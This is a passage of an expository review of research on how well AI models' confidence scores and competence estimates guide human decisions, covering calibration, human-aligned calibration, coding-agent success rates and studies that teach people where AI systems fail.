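For GPT-4o-mini, the median AUC (the same measure as AUROC, here applied to the predictions themselves) was 0.72. Many tables had some tasks above 0.9 and others below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The table a task came from explained only 19 percent of the variance in AUC for GPT-4o-mini and 13 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Knowing GPT-4o-mini's average AUC for each table would therefore reduce the typical error in guessing its AUC on a new task by only about 10 percent, since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9.

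Part of this variation arises because some columns are hard for anyone to predict. To adjust for this, Ren and colleagues divided each AUC by the AUC of a conventional prediction program trained on labeled data. The table then explained 53 percent of the variance for GPT-4o-mini and 48 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Models do seem to have stronger and weaker subjects, relative to what is achievable. But an operator who needs predictions of a certain quality needs to know the undivided AUC, which is hard to predict from the subject.

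This counts against broad statements of competence as much as against scores. For these models, "good with medical data" would have been close to worthless, although it sounds like a condition an operator could use. Ren and colleagues conclude that each prediction task needs its own validation. Their models were small or are now old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

The models also rated their own skill from a description of the data and the target, either as a predicted AUC or on a numerical scale. These ratings were a less reliable guide to skill than the pattern of a model's predictions on unlabeled rows. One observed warning sign was a model giving nearly the same answer for every row. To see this pattern, the operator has to run the model on the real data but doesn't need the correct answers.

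Scores on individual predictions were badly calibrated, often too high or too low across an entire task. Predictions closer to 0 or 1 still tended to be more accurate, but this tendency was strongest on tasks where the model did well. An operator therefore still has to choose the right task, and can't count on the scores to pick out the errors after choosing the wrong one.

### An average over research work

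Companies also measure success on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, examines how coding agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, are speeding up the company's own AI research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By type of work, the estimates were 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves models.

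The 79 and 25 percent figures cover a different set of tasks from the 46 percent figure, so they are not a breakdown of it. The 46 percent figure is for October only and for one range of task lengths. The other two, which are split by type of work, are for August 1 to October 18, and EconoTimes gives no range of lengths for them. Many of the monitoring jobs may have been short. The gap of 54 points between these two figures is still informative because they cover the same period.

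Suppose a task costs $300 if a person does it, and $120 for an agent to attempt and a person to review. If the agent fails, the person does the task after all. With success probability p, trying the agent first costs

$$120 + 300(1-p),$$

which is less than $300 when p is above 0.4. An operator who applied the 46 percent to everything would expect to save $18 per task and would always try the agent first. At 79 percent that saves $117 per task. At 25 percent it loses $45.

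These rates cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise from 23 percent in March. If researchers kept the hardest serving code for themselves, agents would do worse than 25 percent on that code.

The definition of success matters too. In OpenAI's earlier report of the same name, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the success rates excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those tasks failed more often than the others, excluding them made the agents look better than they were. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison.

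### Misjudged competence as miscalibration

Defenders of calibration can answer much of this criticism with a broader definition of the term. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define calibration as a match between something a model produces and the target it should track. A model's confidence in a claim should match how often such claims are correct, and its estimate of its own competence should match how often it succeeds or how useful its actions turn out to be. They argue that a model that misjudges its own competence is therefore miscalibrated, and they call this metacognitive miscalibration.

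The idea covers decisions as well as stated numbers. A model that relies on memory when it should look something up has overestimated its competence, and one that uses a calculator for trivial sums has underestimated it. Hu and colleagues also apply the framework to failures such as stereotyped stories and poor random numbers. They call the framework "diagnostic rather than causal", so they don't claim that miscalibration is the only root cause of these failures.

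This seems right as a description of the experiments above. When Qwen3.5-9B forecasts 80 percent and succeeds 42 percent of the time, its forecasts are miscalibrated in the ordinary sense, except that they predict whether the task will succeed rather than whether an output is correct. It would be unfair to blame calibration for the harm done by miscalibrated forecasts.

But the proposal can be read in two ways. On the usual definition of calibration, Qwen3.5-9B would be perfectly calibrated on TBLite if it forecast 0.42 for every task. Hu and colleagues write of a self-assessment that matches the model's "actual capability", which suggests that the forecast for each task should equal the true probability of success on that task. This standard is stricter, and a reliability diagram can't verify that a model meets it.

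### What a calibrated forecast leaves out

For some decisions, a good forecast for each task would be enough. The choice between the agent and the person depends only on the forecast probability p and the costs, so knowing why the agent fails would not change the decision.

An operator cannot tell from a calibrated forecast alone whether retrying a task will help. Suppose a model forecasts a 0.5 chance of success for each of ten tasks. The forecasts could be calibrated because every attempt at every task has an even chance of success, in which case five attempts at each would solve about 97 percent of the tasks on average. They could also be calibrated because the model always succeeds at five of the tasks and always fails at the other five, in which case more attempts would achieve nothing.

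Real tasks fall somewhere between two extremes: one where a model has the same chance of solving every task, and one where it always solves some tasks and always fails the rest. Suvarna and colleagues found that Tmax-9B solved 55 percent of the TBLite tasks on a single attempt and 84 percent within 32 attempts. If each task had had a 55 percent chance of being solved on each attempt, the model would almost certainly have solved them all within 32. If it had always solved the same tasks, the figure would have stayed at 55 percent.

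Extra attempts also help much less if nobody can tell which one worked. When Tmax-9B had to choose the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, it chose correctly for 55 percent of tasks, although 85 percent had a correct attempt available. Suvarna and colleagues list inadequate checking, repeating the same step and disobeying the instructions among the most common failures of all three models. An operator can deal with inadequate checking by adding an automatic test, but a forecast of 0.5 doesn't indicate that a test is needed.

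The accuracy of a forecast can also depend on the agent harness, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 43 percent of the time with one harness and 25 percent with another, so a forecast of 43 percent would have been accurate with the first and 18 points too high with the second. The ranking of harnesses also varied by model. GLM-5.2 did best with terminus-2, which was the worst harness for Tmax-9B. The request for a forecast didn't mention the harness, so a model had no basis for adjusting its forecast.

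Hu and colleagues could reply that the operator should ask better questions, such as how likely the model is to succeed with a particular harness, to succeed within five attempts, or to fail in a way that a given test would miss. Each answer is a number that can be calibrated, and a model could produce forecasts for hundreds of task variants in minutes. If the forecasts were reliable under every condition, together they would amount to a competence statement, much like the table of averages that the dispatcher could compute from perfect scores.

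The reply is correct but incomplete. Somebody still has to think of asking about the harness, and then check the forecasts under each condition, which takes as many trials as testing the model directly. Knowing why a model struggles with a harness helps somebody think of what to ask. Suvarna and colleagues suspect that terminus-2 is hard for small models because they have to send keystrokes to a live terminal and follow complicated formats. If they are right, an operator can expect, before running any tasks, that small models will have trouble with a new harness that works the same way.

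## What people do with calibrated scores

The vehicle chose between a detour and a call for help by comparing the score with a fixed threshold of 0.95. A person given the same score usually has other things to go by, such as the image itself, the weather or a hunch, so whether calibration helps depends on how they combine the score with what they already believe.

Most studies of this question use a score that gives the probability of an event, such as rain, rather than the probability that an answer is right. With two possible answers, these differ only in wording, since a 0.4 probability of rain is a 0.6 probability that the answer "no rain" is right.

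### Acting on the score alone

The case for calibration is strongest when the score is all a person uses. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, consider a doctor who advises patients online and can see a model's probabilities for each diagnosis. If the doctor knows nothing relevant that the model lacks, correct probabilities are all the doctor needs to choose the action with the best expected result, no matter how much worse some mistakes are than others.

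Small calibration errors then do little harm. Hullman and colleagues cite a result that, for every decision with bounded payoffs, the ECE limits the loss from trusting the scores. In the vehicle's case, asking the supervisor takes one minute, and a detour wastes 20(1 − C) minutes on average, where C is the observed accuracy at that score. If the vehicle uses the score S instead of C, its estimate of the average delay from a detour is off by 20|S − C| minutes, so a wrong choice wastes at most that much time on average. Averaged over all scores, the loss is at most 20 times the ECE, or 0.4 minutes per decision for an ECE of 0.02. This limit does not include any loss from giving daylight and dusk images the same score.

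The argument holds only if the person has no relevant information beyond the model's. This is true of a software rule, and roughly true of someone who sees only the number. But Hullman and colleagues point out that in that case full automation should give the best decisions, and an organization might keep the doctor only for reasons such as liability. Many organizations want a person involved because they expect that person to notice things missing from the model's inputs, for example while talking to a patient. The model's probability is then calibrated given its inputs, but not given those inputs and the doctor's information together. In the extreme case, the doctor's information reveals the diagnosis and the model's is worthless, so a doctor who followed the calibrated score would ignore all the useful information.

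### When trusting higher scores more is a mistake

A doctor who sensibly uses both the score and their own confidence can still go wrong, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They call a person rational if, whenever that person says "yes" at a certain score and level of their own confidence, they would also say "yes" if either were higher. Their theorem states that there are infinitely many situations in which every rational person decides worse than they could, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated and the event is more frequent when the person is more confident.

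Suppose the obstacle detector reports a 0.4 probability of an obstacle half the time and 0.6 the other half. Before seeing the score, a remote supervisor's suspicion that there is an obstacle is high in 40 percent of cases and low in 60 percent, and this split is the same for both scores.

| Score | Supervisor's suspicion | Share of cases | Obstacle present | Best answer | Best rational answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
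| 0.4 | High | 20% | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 | Low | 30% | 20% | No | No |
| 0.6 | High | 20% | 45% | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | Low | 30% | 70% | Yes | Yes |

Both scores are calibrated, because

$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.4, \qquad 0.4 \times 0.45 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.6.$$

The supervisor's suspicion also helps predict obstacles, which are present in 57.5 percent of high-suspicion cases and 45 percent of low-suspicion cases.

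The best answers are right in 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 70 percent of cases. To achieve this, a highly suspicious supervisor has to say "yes" at 0.4 and "no" at 0.6, but a rational supervisor won't trust the higher score less. The best remaining option is to say "yes" at both scores when suspicion is high, which is right in 68 percent of cases.

Long shadows could produce such a pattern if they cause false alarms from both the detector and the supervisor. A shadow would then often be the cause when both raise an alarm, while an alarm from only one would probably mean it had detected something the other missed.

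The loss in this example is only two percentage points, and the calibrated score is still worth having. The supervisor would be right 60 percent of the time by following the score alone and 56 percent by following suspicion alone. The theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are or how much accuracy is usually lost in them. But better scores would not remove the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that it can arise even when the score equals the true probability given all the information available to the machine, because the person may have other information.

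### Calibrating to the person's own confidence

The proposed remedy is to calibrate the scores separately within each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration in which the levels are the groups. The detector would first ask how suspicious the supervisor is, then adjust its score. For a highly suspicious supervisor, it would change 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.45. For an unsuspicious one, it would change 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.7. A supervisor who says "yes" whenever the new score is above 0.5 would be right 70 percent of the time. Since the levels don't overlap, engineers can run an ordinary recalibration method on each one, but they need labeled cases from every level.

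The new scores already reflect the supervisor's view, so the supervisor can act on them alone, and the simple argument for calibration holds again. Hullman and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating with respect to both the person's prediction and the machine's. However, this leaves the supervisor little to do except honestly report a level of suspicion before seeing the score. Scores fitted to one supervisor may also be wrong for another.

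A weaker property, which Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call alignment, is enough to make a rational policy optimal. Scores are aligned with a person's confidence if the event is at least as frequent whenever one of the two is higher and the other is no lower. They prove that if no violation exceeds α, some rational policy comes within 2.5α of the best possible accuracy. This bound is very loose. In the example, the largest violation is 25 percentage points (the drop from 70 to 45 percent), so the bound allows an accuracy loss of 62.5 points, while the actual loss is 2.

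They looked for signs of the problem in 15,063 predictions by 471 people. The tasks were to judge the period of a painting, whether a text was sarcastic, which US city a photograph showed, and whether a person earned over $50,000. People answered, saw advice with a confidence score, and could then revise. At every level of initial confidence, their answers moved further toward "yes" when the advised probability was higher, as the theorem assumes rational people's answers would.

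The advice improved people's predictions on all four tasks, as measured by the AUC. But people with advice did better than the advice alone only on the city task, where alignment was best. For paintings, the AUC was 0.87 for the advice alone, 0.73 for people alone and 0.82 for people with advice. These results fit the theory, although the four tasks can differ in many ways besides alignment, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution.

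### A card game with the same AI and different cards

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a card game designed to vary alignment within a single task. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones, guessed the color of a card drawn at random from the pile, and stated how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. They earned £0.12 for each point won. For every AI score, one type of pile had more red cards than the score indicated and another had fewer by the same amount, so the scores were calibrated over the game.

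Three groups of about 100 people used the same AI but saw different samples of cards. In the misaligned group, the sample favored black when the pile had more red cards than the AI's score indicated, and red when it had fewer. For a given score, people's confidence therefore tended to move in the wrong direction. In the aligned group, the samples were biased in the opposite direction, and the unbiased group saw ordinary random samples. The largest alignment error was 0.20 in the misaligned group, 0.10 in the aligned group and 0.06 in the unbiased group.

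Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez counted how often people's final guess was the pile's majority color, which is the best guess. People in the aligned and unbiased groups corrected a first guess of the minority color more often than people in the misaligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. They did 1 to 2 points worse than the misaligned group when their first guess was already the majority color.

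Better calibration can't explain the difference. In an appendix to their preprint of the study, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) report a measured ECE of 0.036 for the misaligned group, 0.055 for the unbiased group and 0.090 for the aligned group. The misaligned group therefore had the best-calibrated scores but corrected the fewest mistakes. All three groups used the same AI, and the differences in ECE are probably due to chance.

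But the 15 points don't cleanly measure the benefit of alignment, because the groups also made different mistakes, and the AI was in a better position to correct the aligned group's mistakes. When the biased sample pushed someone in the aligned group toward the wrong color, the AI's score always favored the right one. In the misaligned group, the score in such rounds always understated the chance of the right color and could favor the wrong one.

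The test of recalibration was cleaner because another group saw cards drawn in the same way as the misaligned group's. This group's AI scores were recalibrated within four levels of confidence, using data from 302 other people. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12. People finished on the best color about 2 percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been good or bad, though the evidence was weak for bad first guesses. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer recalibration or more data to increase this small gain.

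The theorem doesn't explain much of the difference between the groups either. It gives an upper limit on what a rational person can achieve, but the preprint's appendix reports that this limit was almost the same in every group. People's actual results varied more, so something else must have lowered the misaligned group's results.

### Learning which scores to trust

One possible explanation is that aligned scores are easier to learn from. In the card game, four levels of confidence and 12 possible scores make 48 combinations. A player who assumes nothing has to learn the best guess for each combination in 24 rounds. If the scores are aligned, the player only has to learn four cut-offs, one for each level of confidence, and guess red whenever the score is above the cut-off.

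Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, turned this into a mathematical result about regret, the total a learner loses over T decisions compared with always using the best policy. With H levels of confidence and B possible scores, there are problems on which every learner's expected regret is at least of order

$$\sqrt{H\,B\,T}.$$

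Under perfect alignment, a simple procedure that learns cut-offs has an expected regret of at most order

$$\sqrt{H\,T\log T},$$

which no longer depends on the number of scores.

They also ran learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs had less regret than one that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was the income task, where the frequency of the event did not rise steadily with the score.

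These learners were programs, and people may learn differently. The programs were also shown the outcome of every decision, whatever they had chosen, whereas a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it. If people report their confidence inaccurately, engineers will have trouble checking or improving alignment.

### Does calibration change what people do?

The most direct test is *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, which gave people calibrated or uncalibrated scores and recorded what they did. In the rain task, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity. For each of 20 days, they saw a probability of rain, with no other information about the day, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. They then learned whether it had rained and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

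In the loan task, 175 people played loan officers. They read about a borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, then saw the predicted probability of repayment and could revise their rating. They received a small bonus for good decisions and a penalty for bad ones.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* compared five versions of the scores, with 30 people per version in the rain task and 35 in the loan task. One version used the network's raw scores, and another recalibrated them with isotonic regression. Two more applied a psychological correction, one to the raw scores and the other to the recalibrated scores. The last was a control with random outcomes.

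Recalibration lowered the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but trust ratings did not differ significantly between versions, except that the random control was rated lower. With recalibrated scores, the correlation between the predictions and people's actions was marginally higher in the rain task and slightly lower in the loan task.

This is weaker evidence against calibration than it looks. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so someone who cancels more readily when the score is higher will show much the same correlation before and after calibration. Correlation also doesn't measure whether people cancel on the right days. A couple who would move their wedding indoors at a 30 percent chance of rain needs the 30 percent to be accurate, and the study did not measure the benefit of that accuracy.

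The psychological correction comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people treat risks, which says that people act as if high probabilities were lower than they are and very low ones higher. With the study's settings, people treat a stated 0.9 as about 0.79 and a stated 0.1 as about 0.17. The correction compensates by exaggerating scores before people see them. The study's formula turns a calibrated 0.8 into about 0.94.

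People followed the corrected, recalibrated scores most closely in both tasks. The difference was statistically significant against every other version except the corrected raw scores in the loan task. Some of it may arise because the correction spreads the scores further apart, which makes differences between days or borrowers easier to see. People who follow a score more closely also don't necessarily make better decisions.

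### When exaggerated advice helps

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, did measure whether people's answers were right. The study used the same four tasks, about paintings, sarcasm, cities and income. The "AI" advice was an average of earlier participants' answers and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

People changed their response only about half the time after seeing the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict when people would respond to advice and by how much, then used it to find the display of confidence that should lead to the best final answers. The resulting display was heavily overconfident. It showed even weak advice with considerable confidence, though it never changed which answer the advice favored.

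They then recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and gave them either the original or the exaggerated advice. The exaggerated advice improved accuracy more on nearly all the tasks. Among people in the United Kingdom, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The difference for both countries combined is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

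The likely reason is that people relied too little on good advice. In the original data on paintings, people were right 64 percent of the time on their own and 75.5 percent after seeing the advice, while the advice was right 90 percent of the time. They would have done best by adopting it every time. The advice was also more accurate than the average person on the other three tasks, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. The same exaggeration would presumably do harm if the advice were worse than people's own judgment.

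The participants also got no feedback on individual questions, so they could not discover that the stated confidence was too high. Someone who used such a system for months might learn to discount its stated confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts or changes over time. They acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

### The same low score for different reasons

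In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues report a more favorable result for calibration from their group's earlier work. People performed better and decided faster with calibrated image classifiers than with uncalibrated ones. In this research, "calibrated" includes giving low confidence to images of a kind the model never learned, which the usual definition doesn't require.

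Their own experiment compared two causes of low confidence. In each of five rounds, 130 people had 18 seconds to check a model's labels for 15 animal pictures. They knew that the model could recognize only cats and dogs. A green border meant a confidence of at least 80 percent, and a yellow one meant less. Five labels in every round were wrong, and all five had yellow borders. For half the people, the wrong labels were on cats and dogs. For the other half, they were on animals the model could not recognize, such as squirrels.

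People shown pictures of cats and dogs corrected an average of 4.57 of the five errors, while those shown other animals corrected 4.25. The group shown other animals was about half a second faster and reported a better understanding of how the model worked (3.18 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). The two groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to rely on the model. In written comments, people shown other animals could say why the model had failed, while those shown cats and dogs guessed at causes such as lighting, angle or breed.

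Some participants noticed that only the yellow labels were wrong and still checked every picture. This took time they could have spent on the real errors, but they had some reason to do it, since the tutorial included a warning that the model needed close monitoring.

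## What people do when told where a system fails

Participants in the animal-picture experiment knew in advance that the classifier could recognize only cats and dogs. Operators often know less. They may have an overall accuracy figure, a confidence score for each output, and whatever they learn from watching the system. Researchers have tested how well people learn on their own where a system fails, and what changes when someone tells them.

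### Learning the failures from experience

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied unaided learning in the 2019 paper *Beyond Accuracy* (a different paper from the satellite-image one of the same name). Workers hired online watched objects pass along a virtual assembly line, and an AI called Marvin labeled each one defective or not. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a "compute" button, which always produced the right label but earned them nothing. The true labels were random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on small circles.

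With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin has more than an 80 percent chance of being right. If Marvin is right on 80 percent of all objects, a score of 0.8 on every object would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the player earn more, since accepting everything and computing everything both earn zero on average. A player who knows exactly where Marvin fails earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object.

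Players learned where Marvin failed, but slowly. One player stopped accepting small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and needed dozens of rounds to work out that color didn't matter. Simpler failure regions were easier to learn. Players earned more when Marvin failed on a single combination, such as red squares, than when it failed on both red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider.

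Players also learned more when Marvin failed only inside the failure region. When it failed on 85 or 70 percent of the objects there and never elsewhere, more and more players made the best choice as the game went on. When it failed on 85 percent inside the region and 15 percent outside, they hardly improved, and only about half chose correctly. The payoffs may explain some of this. Outside the region, accepting now earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent instead of 4, so a player who never found the pattern lost little by being cautious. But most real systems fail occasionally everywhere. The obstacle detector, for example, is wrong on 2 percent of daylight images as well as 42 percent of dusk images.

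### What people infer from a few answers

A language model can attempt too many kinds of task for anyone to try them all, so people have to generalize about where it fails from the answers they happen to see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalizations. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

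People did not change their minds for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. Vafa and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and trained a small model to predict when that would happen. The model predicted a change 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

Some sensible inferences turned out to be wrong. Llama-2 correctly tracked which soccer player ended up in which position after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

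Because of such inferences, a more capable model can perform worse in use. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who concludes that the second model is good at math will also give it single-variable calculus problems, and may get more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

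Vafa and colleagues report that this happens with real models when wrong answers matter much more than right ones. Of eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, and worst when wrong answers mattered 99 times as much. At that setting, the measure depends almost entirely on how much people would trust the model on questions it gets wrong. They estimate this trust at between 60 and 63 percent for every model. GPT-4 came last, but only 0.2 percentage points behind the next-worst model and 1.3 points behind the best. The study used 500 sampled pairs of questions, so these small gaps are weak evidence that larger models mislead people more. The results are better evidence that people trust all eight models too much on the questions they get wrong.

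People also seem to start out expecting AI to be good at everything. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), people answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and math, and estimated how another person or an AI had done on each set. Without feedback, they expected an AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they did, but another person to get only 0.8 more. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from subject to subject. With feedback, people made most of their adjustment within four to six sets.

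Seeing an AI fail can make people trust it too little. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalized more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. Together with the trivia results, this suggests that people start with something like a single overall opinion of an AI and adjust it up or down, when they need a separate opinion for each kind of task.

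An experiment from April 2026 gives similar evidence. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

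The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures. If participants had taken the observed success rates at face value, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which can explain why the bids started low but probably doesn't fully explain why they fell so little. Bids differed by about a cent depending on whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams, and this difference was not statistically significant. These averages don't show whether people became more careful with the kind of diagram the tool had got wrong.

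Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more. They now suggest separating whether a tool's failures match what the user expects from how clearly the user can see the pattern. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, even though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. If that is right, a clear description might make even a strange pattern of failures manageable.

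### Telling people about the weak spots

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this on 225 people. The tasks were to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images and identify birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers and descriptions of where the AI did badly.

Each person judged 30 cases. The AI's answers were mock outputs. They were right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five cases in one weak group, and one of five in another. For cases from a weak group, people in the third condition also saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance." The table compares their overall accuracy with that of people working alone and gives 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

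| Task | Weak groups | Gain over working alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | 14 points (6 to 22) |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | Not significant |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | 8 points (0 to 16) |

The AI without descriptions gave no significant gain in any task. But the difference between the AI with descriptions and the AI without them, which isolates the effect of the descriptions, was not significant either. With 25 people in each condition, the experiment could detect only large effects.

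Cabrera and colleagues argue that the descriptions helped because people overrode the AI where they knew it was weak and relied on it more elsewhere. The clearest evidence for overriding is that people who saw only the AI's answers did worse on the woodpeckers than people working alone, and the descriptions removed this harm.

The evidence for greater reliance elsewhere is weaker. On the ordinary hotel reviews, the AI alone raised people's accuracy by about 14 points, and the AI with descriptions raised it by about 21. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more dependable once its errors are confined to known groups. This is plausible, but the 7-point difference is within the margin of error. Ratings of trust and helpfulness didn't differ significantly.

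On the satellite images, people were right about 90 percent of the time without help, so they could catch the AI's mistakes unprompted. The hotel reviews are more puzzling, because descriptions made no significant difference on the short reviews or the excited ones, even though each review had only two possible answers. Anyone who reversed the AI's answer would have been right on seven of those ten reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know what to do with the warning. An instruction such as "Usually wrong here, so pick the other answer" might have worked better than a percentage.

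### Lessons written by a program

Someone has to find the weak groups before describing them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automates both steps. A program finds regions of similar cases where people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each region from examples inside and outside it. The program then searches for images outside the region that match the description and images inside it that don't, and the language model revises the text. One description began as a highway at night in various weather. After the program found a similar image of a busy city street, the language model added that the roads were empty.

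People learned these rules in short lessons. They judged an example, found out whether they and the AI were right, then read the description of the region and saw more examples from it. They looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car in one task, and answered exam questions with GPT-3.5's help in the other. Some people also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI whenever a case fell in one of the regions.

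| Condition | Accuracy, traffic lights | Accuracy, exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With practice but no descriptions | 80.4% | not tested |
| With full lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With full lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

For traffic lights, people who took the full lessons were 5.4 points more accurate than people who used the AI without training. This was the only significant improvement. People who practiced with feedback, on examples from regions that a different method had found, were 3.2 points more accurate than the untrained group. With about 50 people in each condition, the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of training could be due to chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the lessons as a whole than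 for the descriptions in them.

However well a description identifies an AI's failures, overriding the AI helps only where the person is more likely to be right. People alone got 53 percent of the exam questions right, so a subject in which the AI gets 60 percent right may be a failure region and still give them no reason to override it. Mozannar and colleagues add that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people may already have had much of the warning they needed.

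In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) studied why teaching people a language model's failure patterns often disappoints. They grouped the questions in two datasets by existing labels and found sizable groups on which a model was error-prone, so there were patterns to teach. People who learned the patterns became better at anticipating the model's errors, but the combined accuracy of person and model did not improve. Stringham and colleagues think that how well people anticipate errors is the better measure of teaching, and that programs for finding failure patterns still need work.

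An operator who expects a system to fail can sometimes work around the failure without doing the system's task herself. For example, a dispatcher who expects the obstacle detector to fail at dusk can send another vehicle or wait until morning.

### Steering around a failure

People can also change the situation so that the failure never arises. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from DARPA's explainable AI program, which aimed to make the behavior of learning systems understandable to their users. Players of the strategy game StarCraft II defended a base against waves of enemies with two groups of five marines. They could control both groups or hand one over to an AI.

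Druce and colleagues had altered the AI so that it failed in about a third of the waves. Its marines would stop shooting and walk toward the enemy when, for example, an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. An explanation system showed players replays of the AI's actions and the factors behind them.

After the explanations, players understood better when the AI would fail, chose better when to use it, and scored higher. They had also practiced more by then, but Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations. Many players used their own marines to lure enemies out of the bottom left quarter so the AI could keep fighting. A confidence score that dropped whenever the trigger occurred would have warned them about the failure, but they would still have had to work out what to change.

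Teaching players where the AI failed took effort, and a line in a manual might not have been enough. Players were used to commercial games, in which the AI rarely fails so badly. Some dismissed the AI as terrible after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way, or decided that the AI was "scared of the big enemies." Druce and colleagues responded with a guided tutorial, explanations that players read aloud and discussed, and contrasting examples of good and bad behavior.

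The failures were also unusually easy to describe because the researchers had planted them. Druce and colleagues had an earlier agent that played the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person. Its score fell sharply when they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, or moved the player elsewhere. The agent had memorized good moves for familiar situations, and the researchers could not get sensible explanations of its choices. An accurate statement of such an agent's competence could do little more than list the situations where it has succeeded.

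### What makes a description usable

The assembly-line results support using failure regions that can be defined with few conditions. A person can remember "dusk" or "low sun on a wet road," but probably not 243 combinations of conditions. Cabrera and colleagues recommend short descriptions that suggest what to do. They would limit these to common or serious failures, because people start to ignore constant warnings. In the traffic-light task, when recommendations were added to the lessons, accuracy fell from 82.6 to 79.9 percent and the time per image rose from 5.9 to 7.6 seconds. The drop in accuracy may be due to chance, but the recommendations didn't help.

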